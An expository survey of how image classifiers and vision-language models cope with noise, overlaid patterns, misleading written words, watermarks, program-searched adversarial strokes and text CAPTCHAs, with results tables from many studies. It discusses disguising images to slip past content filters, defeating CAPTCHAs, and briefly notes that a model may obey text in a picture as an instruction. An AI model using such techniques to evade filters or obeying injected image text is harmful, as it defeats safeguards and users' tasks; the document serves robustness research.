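Error consistency is κ = (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. It equals 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, if a person and a network each get 60% right, they would agree on 52% of the pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 64%, κ is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25.

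Averaged over the 17 picture sets, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.28. Noisy Student was the most accurate network by far, but its error consistency was 0.17, below the plain ResNet-50's 0.21. On the 12 sets where the best networks beat people, including uniform noise, more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these human answers. They argued that noise width and blur radius have no common scale, so they ranked every test condition by how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures. They excluded the conditions in which people were only guessing, because the errors of two observers who are both guessing can't be meaningfully compared.

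Under moderate noise, convolutional networks often got the same pictures wrong as people and gave the same wrong answers. Transformers did so less often. Under stronger noise that people could still partly read, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell to nearly zero. A network that answered "bottle" to every picture would also have near-zero error consistency with people, because it would get only the bottles right, regardless of which pictures people could read. At both noise levels, people agreed with each other much more than any network agreed with them.

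The accuracy gap between networks and people has closed in the laboratory test, but their errors still differ. A network that matches average human accuracy under noise can still miss pictures that people find easy. This difference can be useful when a person checks the network's answers, since the person will catch some of its errors.

### Vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested eleven open vision-language models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three severities. Their main results come from the nine models that answered without reasoning first. The more informative of their two tests used 869 of MMBench's multiple-choice questions about pictures. The nine models answered about 88% of these correctly with clean pictures and just over 40% with no picture.

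A model that can't see the picture still gets many answers right from the wording of the question, so a drop of 13 points is larger than it looks. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the accuracy gained from having the picture, which averaged 47 points. The table gives drops at the highest severity, and its last column divides each family's average drop in the same way.

| Model family | Drop from shot noise, points | Drop from upsampling, points | Share of the picture's benefit lost to shot noise |
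|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 28.7 | 11% |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 | 33.5 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 | 30.6 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9 | 32.1 | 29% |

Upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation (here with a scale factor of 6), was the most harmful alteration for every model on MMBench. Elastic stretching lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points at the highest severity, and even mild glass blur lowered it by 8 on average. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disturb the small patches that the models divide a picture into, while noise leaves objects in place. They did not test this explanation.

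However, the comparison with noise depends on the strengths tested. The Gaussian noise had standard deviations of only 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. Allowing for the contrast cut, the strongest is about half as strong as the noise at which people scored 75% in 2018. At the weakest setting, average accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, or one or two questions out of 869. Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful alterations for any model at any severity.

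Shot noise lowered accuracy more, possibly because it was stronger. Its settings were 25, 10 and 5, with lower numbers meaning more noise. If these are the average number of photons that reach a white pixel, as is usual in such simulations, a mid-grey pixel at the strongest setting receives an average of 2.5. The standard deviation of its brightness is √2.5/5, or about 0.32, three times that of the strongest Gaussian noise. *VLM-RobustBench* is good evidence that these models withstand mild noise, but much weaker evidence of how they handle heavy Gaussian noise.

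Saxena and colleagues also report corruption error, which expresses a model's errors as a percentage of a baseline's, using Gemma 3 as the baseline in place of AlexNet. Noise looks like the easiest category, with a mean of 77% across the models compared with 86% for simple switches such as flipping the picture. This may be partly because the baseline did badly, since Gemma lost more accuracy to strong shot noise than any other family. The largest Qwen3-VL model made 56% as many errors as Gemma under noise and about 63% as many on clean pictures, so most of its lead came from answering more questions correctly even without noise.

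The other test, MMMU-Pro, has harder questions from academic subjects. It is of little use for measuring the effect of noise because accuracy was only 12 points higher with the picture than without it, and one small Qwen3-VL model did slightly better on altered pictures than on clean ones.

No people took either test, so *VLM-RobustBench* cannot show whether these models have caught up with human readers under noise.

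The type of question can change which model looks most robust. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested vision-language models with yes-or-no questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. As the pictures got noisier, the models increasingly switched from "yes" to "no", and their accuracy fell towards zero. Qwen3-VL-8B did worst under Gaussian noise and both kinds of blur tested, but in *VLM-RobustBench* it had the second-lowest corruption error for noise on MMBench.

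Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions. A model that answers "no" to nearly every noisy image can score close to zero only if the correct answer is nearly always "yes". If the correct answers had all been "no", the same responses would have looked like perfect robustness to noise. A yes-or-no test therefore needs equal numbers of both answers and a separate score for each.

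## How much accuracy patterns laid over photographs cost

Overlays can reduce accuracy far more than mild noise does. Half-transparent circles halved the score of one of the strongest image classifiers of 2024 on full-size photographs, and it classified almost no small ones correctly. Diamonds at the same opacity lowered its score on full-size photographs by only a few points.

Noise and overlays differ partly because averaging over pixels removes more of the noise. Averaging over a patch of 14 by 14 pixels divides the standard deviation of random noise by 14. A circle changes a run of neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so averaging removes little of it, and its edges can look like the edges of an object.

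### Circles, squares, diamonds and a knit pattern

Jabary and colleagues used ImageNette, a set of about 10,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. For their main test on full-size pictures, they kept only photographs that every network classified correctly without a pattern, so accuracy started at 100%. For a second test, they shrank all the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels, a common size for CAPTCHAs. The networks classified 85% to 94% of these correctly without a pattern.

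The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost with the overlaid pattern at 50% opacity. The first number in each cell is for full-size pictures and the second is for small ones. ViT-H-14 and EVA02 are vision transformers, ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and ResNet is an enlarged ResNet-50.

| Network | Circles | Squares | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H-14 | 49 / 86 | 31 / 79 | 7 / 33 |
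| EVA02 | 44 / 70 | 42 / 70 | 26 / 55 |
| ConvNeXt | 62 / 83 | 56 / 73 | 34 / 61 |
| ResNet | 60 / 80 | 68 / 88 | 69 / 87 |

Circles lowered accuracy most for the first three networks, but squares and diamonds lowered it more for ResNet. Even similar transformers had different weaknesses. On full-size pictures, ViT-L-14 lost 30 points to circles and 12 to diamonds, while the larger ViT-H-14 lost 49 and 7. A test with a single pattern would therefore give a misleading ranking.

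The knit pattern, a diamond pattern with overlapping shapes, reduced accuracy much less. In another test on 5,000 photographs, knit at 66% opacity lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy by 8 points, while circles lowered it by 80.

Jabary and colleagues scored each altered picture with a mixture of four image-quality measures, on which a lower number means more damage. Circles at 31% opacity and knit at 43% scored nearly the same (0.31 and 0.32), but the circles pushed the correct class down the networks' ranking by 53 places on average, and the knit by only 4. Shape therefore matters in some way that the score doesn't measure. Circles may change more of the picture, but Jabary and colleagues don't report how much of the photograph each pattern covers, and they did not investigate why the effects differ.

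Accuracy falls as the patterns become more opaque, but not evenly. Circles at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% opacity lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy by 4, 12, 28 and 49 points on full-size pictures, and by 21, 48, 71 and 86 points on small ones. Circles at 30% opacity therefore did about as much harm on small pictures as circles at 50% did on full-size ones. ResNet lost 64 points on small pictures at 20% opacity.

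Shrinking the photographs did little harm by itself: ViT-H-14 still classified 93% of the small ones correctly. With circles at 50% opacity, it classified 51% of the large photographs correctly. If the two kinds of damage were independent, it should have classified about 47% of the small photographs with circles correctly (0.93 × 0.51), but it managed less than 8%. A likely reason is that a small photograph has less detail to begin with. ViT-H-14 works on photographs 378 pixels wide, which have nearly nine times as many pixels as one of 128 by 128, and enlarging a small photograph doesn't restore the missing detail.

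The comparison between sizes is not quite fair, because the large pictures were chosen to be easy for every network. In the test on 5,000 unfiltered photographs, circles at 43% opacity lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy by 48 points, well above the 28-point drop at 40% opacity on the easy pictures. Choosing easy pictures probably makes the loss on full-size photographs look smaller, but the gap between sizes looks too wide for this to be the only cause.

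Jabary and colleagues claim that people can still recognize these pictures and conclude that machines have not matched human performance, but they ran no human test. The claim is easy to believe for mild patterns. For circles at 50% opacity on a photograph 128 pixels wide, nobody knows how much of the 86-point accuracy loss people would also show.

### Disguised photographs

People who post forbidden pictures often alter them so that automatic filters miss what a viewer can still recognise. To test classifiers on this problem, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, altered ImageNet photographs in 22 ways, including overlays of icons, text, coloured patterns and other photographs. The other alterations change colours, bend or cut up the picture, place it inside another scene, or repaint it in the style of a texture or painting.

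Nineteen of the 22 types are open for training. Stimberg and colleagues held out the other three for testing:

- a coloured pattern over a grey version of the photograph
- triangular areas with reduced contrast
- the photograph placed at an angle inside another picture, for example on a phone screen

A photograph counts as correct only if the network classifies all three altered versions correctly. If a network got 80% right on each type and its mistakes were independent, it would score 51%. This strict rule suits the problem, because someone trying to get past a filter can try several disguises and needs only one to work.

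The test uses the same 16 broad categories as the 2018 noise comparison. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a classifier that recognised only dogs would score almost 53% if every picture counted equally. Stimberg and colleagues therefore give each category equal weight. The best CLIP model they tested scored 55.5% with equal weights and 28.8% without them.

Stimberg and colleagues first tested 38 ready-made networks that had not been trained on the alterations. The best, a vision transformer called ViT-B8, classified about 62% of photographs correctly under all three held-out alterations. Larger networks did better within each family, as usually did networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs. The scores broadly followed accuracy on clean photographs.

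Pretraining helped less consistently than size. It helped one family of convolutional networks on every alteration but gave mixed results for ConvNeXt, and it hardly helped a vision transformer that Stimberg and colleagues trained themselves. The best network depended on the alteration. The largest ConvNeXt beat the best transformer on 8 of the 22 types, and CLIP models were unusually good at classifying photographs placed inside other scenes, perhaps because such pictures are common on the web.

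An overlay or texture that means nothing to a person can still resemble one of a network's classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified many photographs repainted with textures as elephants, probably because some of the textures were grey like elephant skin. It also classified many photographs as clocks when they were shrunk and tilted on a black background.

**Training on ordinary altered pictures.** The researchers then trained ResNet-50 with seven common kinds of data augmentation, none of them designed for this test. All seven raised the score, and MixUp raised it by far the most. MixUp blends two training photographs and gives the result a matching blend of their labels:

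x' = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y' = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the photographs, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first equation has the same form as an overlay, with a second photograph as the pattern, so it makes sense that MixUp helped most with overlaid icons, text and photographs. It improved accuracy on 15 of the 19 training types, even though the network had seen none of them. AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, helped with the low-contrast triangles but not with photographs placed inside other scenes.

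**Training on the 19 alterations.** Even small ResNets became accurate on the alterations they were trained on, but their accuracy improved much less on the three held-out ones. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 did clearly worse than larger pretrained networks that were not trained on any of them.

Gains carried over mostly between similar types. Training on overlaid text, halftone dots or shifted lines helped with the coloured pattern, while training on photographs pasted into other photographs helped a little with the tilted ones. As Stimberg and colleagues added types one at a time, the score on the held-out types jumped when they added a related type and otherwise barely changed. Four training methods meant to cope with distribution shift gave no significant improvement.

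Training on searched noise, known as adversarial training, lowered accuracy on the held-out alterations, whether or not the network also trained on the other 19 types. But it improved accuracy on seven of those 19 types, including overlaid icons and text, when the network otherwise saw only clean photographs.

The legibility check was weak. Stimberg and colleagues made each alteration as hard as they could for one large network, then looked at 50 examples themselves and accepted the settings if there were at most two they couldn't classify. Two failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, and a photograph counts only if it survives three alterations. The researchers later argued that nearly all the labels remained valid, because a transformer trained on the 19 types scored above 90% on each. That argument is unconvincing, because a retrained network can learn to classify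 pictures that people can't, as happened with LAION-C.

They also tried to estimate the highest realistic score by pooling networks. If a photograph counts as correct under an alteration whenever either of the two best networks classifies it correctly, the score rises from 62% to 80%. With all 38 networks it reaches 95%, but lucky guesses account for some of that. So there was probably room to improve by nearly 20 points, although this doesn't measure how well people would do.

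### Overlays that carry meaning

Unlike a circle, a written word laid over a photograph might be relevant to whether it shows a dog, and networks trained on captions treat the word as evidence. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP names the handwritten label stuck to an object instead of the object. They described this behavior as "reading first, looking later."

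CLIP classifies a picture by turning it into a list of numbers u, turning each candidate label into a list v, and choosing the label with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A word in the photograph can move u towards the list for that word, and this happens late in the network. *Not What You Asked For* describes attention heads in the last layers that pass information from patches with writing to the classification token. *Dyslexify* (2025) reduces the effect by suppressing such heads without retraining the network, which supports the idea that they cause it.

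*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people wrote an unrelated word on a sticky note, placed it next to an object and took a picture. In one photograph, a clock stands beside a note with the word "taxi" on it. The note is a flanker rather than an overlay because it covers none of the object. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from what the note adds to the picture.

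The researchers also made a control version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. They made a third version with the same word typed digitally on it. The network had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99% | 34% | 26% |
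| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99% | 81% | 75% |
| LLaVA 13B | 99% | 58% | 55% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The first two rows are CLIP-type networks, and the others are vision-language models. A blank note barely lowered accuracy. A note with a word on it pushed the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model well below chance, so the model usually chose the word over the object. Across 99 CLIP-type networks, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and typed words by 36. Larger notes lowered it more.

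The number of parameters made no noticeable difference among these 99 networks, but the training pictures did. Versions of the same small transformer, trained by the same team on different web collections, scored between 68% and 92% with the handwritten words. One of the weaker collections contained pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected for matching their captions well, and networks trained on it seem to have inherited that model's weakness. Among transformers trained on the same data, those with smaller patches usually lost more accuracy, perhaps because small patches make writing easier to read.

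A classifier can also learn during training to treat a mark as evidence for a class when a person wouldn't. Many ImageNet photographs in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, an older convolutional network, learned to associate these characters with cartons. This shortcut works on ImageNet's test photographs because they come from the same kind of source. On a photograph of something else, the same watermark wrongly counts as evidence for a carton.

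*Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes and that every network in the study was sensitive to them. It warns that a network adapted to a new task can retain this sensitivity. Leaving out the most watermark-sensitive features during adaptation reduced the reliance on watermarks with no significant loss of accuracy.

For geometric overlays such as circles, the useful measurement is how often the network fails. For meaningful overlays such as words or watermarks, testers should also record which wrong answer the network gives, and compare the overlay with a blank mark of the same size in the same place. Without the blank mark, testers can't separate the effect of the meaning from the effect of hiding part of the picture.

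### Current vision-language models

Since 2025, the losses have shrunk for some overlays and remained nearly total for at least one. The clearest improvement is on misleading labels. In the table above, GPT-4o lost only 3 points to handwritten words and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8. The two LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder, which is very easily misled, but the one with the larger language model lost 14 points while the other lost 41. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can make up for a weak encoder. Larger models don't always lose less, though. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, lost 28 points, twice as many as LLaVA 34B.

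*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still biases the CLIP encoders inside many vision-language models. Changing the parts of the encoder responsible for this bias substantially improved several recent models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. *QuISE* (2026) adds that a model may also follow text in a picture as an instruction, which can replace the task the user gave it.

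Text and watermarks do less harm when they aren't chosen to mislead. Saxena and colleagues also tested text, watermarks and a masking grid. On MMBench, at the mildest setting, these overlays lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points in the cases where they ranked among a model's five most harmful alterations. At the strongest setting, none of the three ranked in the top five for any of the nine models. The fifth most harmful alteration lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points, depending on the model, so each overlay lowered it by no more than that.

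The grid lowered accuracy more on the harder MMMU-Pro questions, where at full strength it took 7 points off the largest Qwen3-VL model's score. That model scored only 17 points higher with the unaltered picture than with no picture.

Documents are more vulnerable, because a watermark there competes with other text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, put half-transparent marks on 100 pages of text, charts and tables and asked four vision-language models multiple-choice questions about them. They report the share of correct answers that a model lost:

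loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy with the watermark) / clean accuracy

InternVL-2.5 lost the most accuracy, 36%, on chart questions with several correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing on text and tables and at most 7% on charts. Five marks scattered over the page usually lowered accuracy more than a single mark of the same total area. The word "MARK" lowered it more than a plain rectangle in the same place, which fits the sticky-note result. With only 100 documents, differences of a few percent mean little, but the gap between Qwen2.5-VL and the other models is large enough to take seriously.

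The most striking failure comes from text laid over other text. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used a font that draws one phrase in thin, sharp outlines over another in soft shading, such as "SORRY ROBOT" over "HAPPY HUMAN". They made 300 such pictures and tested six models from three companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Ten people also read the pictures, two people per picture, with no time limit. The table gives the share of phrases transcribed without error.

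| Reader and phrase | 512 by 512 pixels | 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People, outlined phrase | 99.7% | 0% |
| People, shaded phrase | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Models, outlined phrase | 80.3 to 99.7% | 0% |
| Models, shaded phrase | 0 to 1% | 93.7 to 100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases, while the models read only the outlined one. Describing the two layers in the prompt and telling the models to ignore the outlines made almost no difference. With this prompt, the Gemini models usually returned two phrases, but the second was almost never right. Most of the time the models gave a phrase unrelated to the shaded one, and sometimes they got a few letters right and filled in the rest.

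The models can read the shading, since they did so almost perfectly at 64 by 64 pixels, where the thin outlines disappear. When both are visible, the outlines seem to keep the models from reading the shading. İncidelen and colleagues tested only one font, did not show the models each layer alone at full size, and left out the strongest models of late 2026. But unlike Jabary and colleagues, they checked that people could read the pictures, so illegible text can't explain the failure.

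Shrinking a picture improved the models' accuracy here but lowered the classifiers' accuracy in the test with circles, probably because the steps came in a different order. İncidelen and colleagues shrank the finished picture, which removed the thin outlines and kept the broad shading. Jabary and colleagues appear to have shrunk the photographs first and then added the pattern, so the photographs lost detail while the pattern stayed intact. Shrinking can therefore help when the overlay is finer than the target, but it is not a general fix.

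## When added lines defeat recognition of digits, letters and objects

A few lines change far fewer pixels than a pattern laid over a whole photograph, and on handwritten digits they often do limited harm. On photographs, a handful of lines can change most of a classifier's answers, but the studies that report this used programs to search for lines that cause errors. Letters with lines through them have been tested the longest, because websites used them for years to keep automated programs out. Networks trained on such letters read them at least as well as people.

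### Lines across handwritten digits

Mu and Gilmer tested six networks on digits altered with their dotted line, zigzag or stripe, a band in which black and white are swapped. The table shows the percentage of digits each network read correctly.

| Network | Clean | Dotted line | Zigzag | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.22 | 98.09 | 91.79 | 91.47 |
| Searched noise, A | 98.40 | 93.15 | 70.09 | 62.54 |
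| Searched noise, B | 98.45 | 88.92 | 76.00 | 80.20 |
| Searched noise, C | 98.93 | 91.55 | 82.07 | 76.31 |
| Capsule | 99.39 | 95.74 | 83.83 | 30.30 |
| ABS | 98.99 | 98.46 | 96.19 | 24.39 |

The plain network trained only on clean digits. Networks A, B and C trained on noise found by search, and for C a second neural network produced that noise. The capsule network groups its features into bundles meant to represent parts of an object. ABS (analysis by synthesis) learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the picture.

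The zigzag lowered every network's accuracy much more than the dotted line did. This may be because the zigzag has long unbroken segments and sharp corners, as a 2, a 4 or a 7 does, while a row of dots looks less like part of a digit. Mu and Gilmer didn't test this explanation, and the zigzag may instead do more damage because it adds more white pixels.

Networks trained on searched noise misread 18% to 30% of the digits with a zigzag, compared with 8% for the plain network. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work showing that network A resists small changes by cutting pixel values off at about 0.5. This works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't protect against a bright line, which is well above the cut-off. The cut-off probably also explains why brightening the whole picture lowered A's accuracy to 44.64%, while the plain network still scored 97.32%. It doesn't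 explain why A did worse than the plain network on the zigzag.

ABS made fewer than half as many mistakes as the plain network on digits with a zigzag, but it misread three quarters of the digits with a stripe. The zigzag leaves most of the digit matching the right model. The stripe inverts the middle of the picture, which changes many of the pixels that the models have to account for, so the right model may no longer fit best.

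The relative corruption error defined earlier shows how much of each loss comes from the line. Here the plain network is the baseline and there is only one severity. For ABS on the zigzag, the clean error is 1.01% and the zigzag error 3.81%, while the plain network's errors are 0.78% and 8.21%:

Relative CE = (3.81 − 1.01) / (8.21 − 0.78) = 2.80 / 7.43 = 0.38

ABS therefore lost about 38% as much accuracy to the zigzag as the plain network did. Network A lost nearly four times as much as the plain network, a ratio of (29.91 − 1.60) / 7.43 = 3.81.

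The same formula can make a mild problem look severe. Network B misread 24% of the digits with a zigzag and only 11% of those with a dotted line, but its relative score is 3.0 on the zigzag and 8.4 on the dotted line. The plain network lost only 1.13 points to the dots, and dividing by such a small loss makes the ratio large. Averages can also mislead. ABS coped best with both kinds of line, but its mean relative score over all 15 alterations is 234%, which looks poor. The stripe alone contributes 64 of those 234 points.

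Mu and Gilmer also continued training the plain network on altered digits. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on each test.

| Further training | Dotted line | Zigzag | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.09 | 91.79 | 91.47 |
| The other 30 alterations | 98.81 | 96.13 | 75.36 |
| All 31 alterations | 98.82 | 97.92 | 98.21 |
| Only the alteration in the test | 99.27 | 99.05 | 99.28 |

Training on zigzags brought the network almost back to its accuracy on clean digits, so even a small network could recognize digits despite the line. Training on the other 30 alterations removed about half of its zigzag errors, but these included the dotted line and a plain straight line, so the zigzag was not wholly new to the network. When each of the 31 alterations was left out in turn, training on the other 30 raised average accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

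Training on the other 30 corruptions nearly tripled the network's errors on the stripe corruption. One of the 30 inverts the whole image, which may have taught the network to expect the same polarity across an image, but Mu and Gilmer don't investigate the cause.

### Lines that a program searched for

Three studies used programs to find a few strokes that make a photograph classifier fail. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, used coloured scratches. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, used straight black lines as thick as a marker pen's. Nara and Matsui used thin black curves. The success rates are hard to compare because the studies define success differently.

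| Study | Strokes | Classifier and pictures | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jere and colleagues | 4 curves, unlimited pixel values | ResNet-50, ImageNet | a wrong class picked in advance | 98.77% |
| Jere and colleagues | 4 curves, unlimited pixel values | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | a wrong class picked in advance | 97.20% |
| Jere and colleagues | 2 curves, normal colours | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong class | 70% |
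| Khachaturov and colleagues | 4 lines | YOLOv8n-cls, ImageNet | any change of answer | 54.8% |
| Khachaturov and colleagues | 9 lines | YOLOv8n-cls, ImageNet | any change of answer | 81.8% |
| Nara and Matsui | 1 curve | ResNet-50, 101 classes | any wrong class | 16% |
| Nara and Matsui | 3 curves | ResNet-50, 101 classes | any wrong class | 62% |
| Nara and Matsui | 3 curves | ViT-B/32, 101 classes | any wrong class | 43% |

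The first two results are the most striking and the least realistic. The scratches covered less than 5% of the pixels, but their values could fall outside the range from black to white. Ordinary picture files can't store such values, and no pen can draw them. With normal colours, the attack's success rate on ImageNet fell to 70% for two curves and 33% for two straight lines, even though any wrong answer now counted. Normal colours worked better on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, where one curve produced the chosen wrong class 66% of the time and three curves 92%.

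The number of classes also matters. Khachaturov and colleagues count any change in the network's top answer among a thousand ImageNet classes, whether or not the first answer was right. In one of their examples, the answer changes from tree frog to chameleon, a much smaller mistake than changing from volcano to sundial. Nara and Matsui used only 101 fairly distinct classes because they thought a wrong answer would be too easy to get on ImageNet. They also used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Their lower rates therefore don't show that their curves were weaker.

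YOLOv8n-cls, a small classifier from the YOLO family of networks used mostly for object detection, changed its answer on 15.2% of 500 photographs with one added line and on 87.8% with twelve. Khachaturov and colleagues report no result for other classifiers.

Nara and Matsui looked for errors that they could describe in words, such as a helicopter being classified as an airplane when three circles were added. One curve drawn on a leopard's body changed ResNet-50's label to "mayfly", and one line on a wrench changed it to "umbrella". They got the same errors when they drew similar marks on other photographs of leopards and wrenches. These cases suggest that some strokes cause errors through their shape and rough position, and don't need an exact arrangement of pixels. However, Nara and Matsui show selected examples and don't report how often similar marks work on new photographs.

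A stroke can also cause an error by covering part of the object. In one photograph of a crab, the drawn curves hid the part of the body that ResNet-50 had relied on, according to a map of the regions that most affected its answer. The network then relied on a leg and answered "ant". Black lines on a photograph both add a shape and hide part of the image, so how often they fool a classifier doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the added shape.

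### What random lines would do

None of the three studies reports how often random lines of the same number, length and thickness change the classifier's answer. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the 54.8% comes from adding four lines and how much from the search.

A search can succeed often even if random lines almost never do. Suppose that only one in a thousand random sets of four lines changes the answer on a given photograph. If a program tried 1,000 independent sets, the chance of finding at least one that works would be

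1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Real searches improve their lines step by step, so they should need fewer tries than random guessing. A success rate of 54.8% is therefore possible whether random lines have almost no effect or make the network misclassify a large share of pictures.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the position of scratches matters. In an early attempt, Jere and colleagues kept the scratches at their initial random positions and searched only for colours within the normal range. This succeeded about 2% of the time, and the rate rose sharply when they also searched for positions. But they changed the search method at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The 98.77% result also used randomly positioned scratches, but there the program searched for each scratch pixel's value without limits, which apparently made up for the poor placement.

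Nara and Matsui tested whether curves that a program found to fool one network also fool another, using copies that people drew by hand. Copies that had fooled ResNet-50 also fooled the transformer ViT-B/32 in 13% to 27% of cases, and copies that had fooled ViT-B/32 also fooled ResNet-50 in 0% to 20%. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the network the curves were found for. Random curves would probably fool a network less often than these copies, which had already fooled another one, although some of the transferred errors may come from photographs that are easy to disturb.

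A classifier's answer changes easily for some photographs. For a drawing test, Khachaturov and colleagues printed 20 photographs several times and scanned the prints. YOLOv8n-cls changed its answer in about a third of the scans without any added lines, more than twice the rate for one line chosen by search in the digital test. Twenty photographs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows why a study of drawn lines needs an unmarked control. Khachaturov and colleagues used one to exclude the prints whose answer had changed without lines.

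The missing test would take little effort. A researcher could draw random lines of the same number, length, width and colour on the same photographs, repeat this perhaps 20 times, and compare the share of answers that change with the result for the lines found by search.

### Text CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that people should pass and programs should fail. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) traces the first one to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista wanted to stop programs from adding spam links to its database. Later versions asked people to type distorted letters. These tests are a rough natural experiment on crossing lines, because website operators kept adding clutter and attackers kept building programs to read the text despite it.

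EZ-Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA that Yahoo used, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik report that their program read the word correctly 92% of the time. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard then studied several CAPTCHAs in commercial use, which they called human interaction proofs. They found that most were pure recognition tasks, which a trained network could easily solve.

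Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, split the problem into two steps. A program first located the characters, and then a small convolutional network read them one at a time. If the program locates all the characters with probability s and reads each one with probability r, it solves a puzzle of n characters with probability

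s × rⁿ

The table gives their results for four systems.

| CAPTCHA | Clutter | All characters located | One character read, once located | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, first version | textures and grids | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Yahoo, second version | connected lines and arcs | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Ticketmaster | criss-crossing lines | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | none, but warped letters that often touch | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

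Ticketmaster's puzzles had about 6.2 characters on average, so the program solved 0.166 × 0.823^6.2, or about 5%, of them, which was enough to defeat the test. Chellapilla and colleagues estimated that a CAPTCHA should let a program through no more than once in 10,000 tries, because a failed try uses almost no resources.

Programs solved more of Yahoo's puzzles after it switched to lines and arcs. The new version also stopped using dictionary words, but the programs didn't use a dictionary. Google's puzzles had no lines but were as hard as Ticketmaster's because the letters ran into each other. Lines helped a CAPTCHA mainly when they made it hard to tell where one letter ended and the next began. Each program for locating the letters was simple, however, and Chellapilla and colleagues expected better ones to do well on the harder puzzles too.

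The same team then took the first step away. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), they showed people and a network one character at a time, roughly centred, with random arcs drawn over it. Foreground arcs had the same colour as the letters and could join them together. Background arcs had the colour of the background and cut the letters into pieces. Thin arcs were 2 pixels wide and thick ones 4 to 5 pixels, to match the thin and thick parts of letters in the Times font. An arc density D sets the number of arcs for a picture of width W and height H and a font of size S:

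N = ⌈D × W × H / S²⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 90 by 50 pixels with a 30-point letter gets 3 arcs at density 0.5 and 13 at density 2.5. The table shows the percentage of characters that the network misread.

| Arcs | Density 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin foreground | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 3.07 |
| Thick foreground | 0.27 | 2.08 | 6.11 | 22.95 | 34.04 |
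| Thick foreground, not crossing the letter | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Thin background | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Thick background | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 1.16 |

The network did as well as or better than 44 employees of a software company in every condition. With thin foreground arcs, people read nearly everything up to density 1.5, after which their accuracy fell quickly, while the network stayed above 95%. Both did much worse with thick arcs, which covered so much of the letter that nobody could read it. The densest thick arcs don't count as perturbations under the definition used here.

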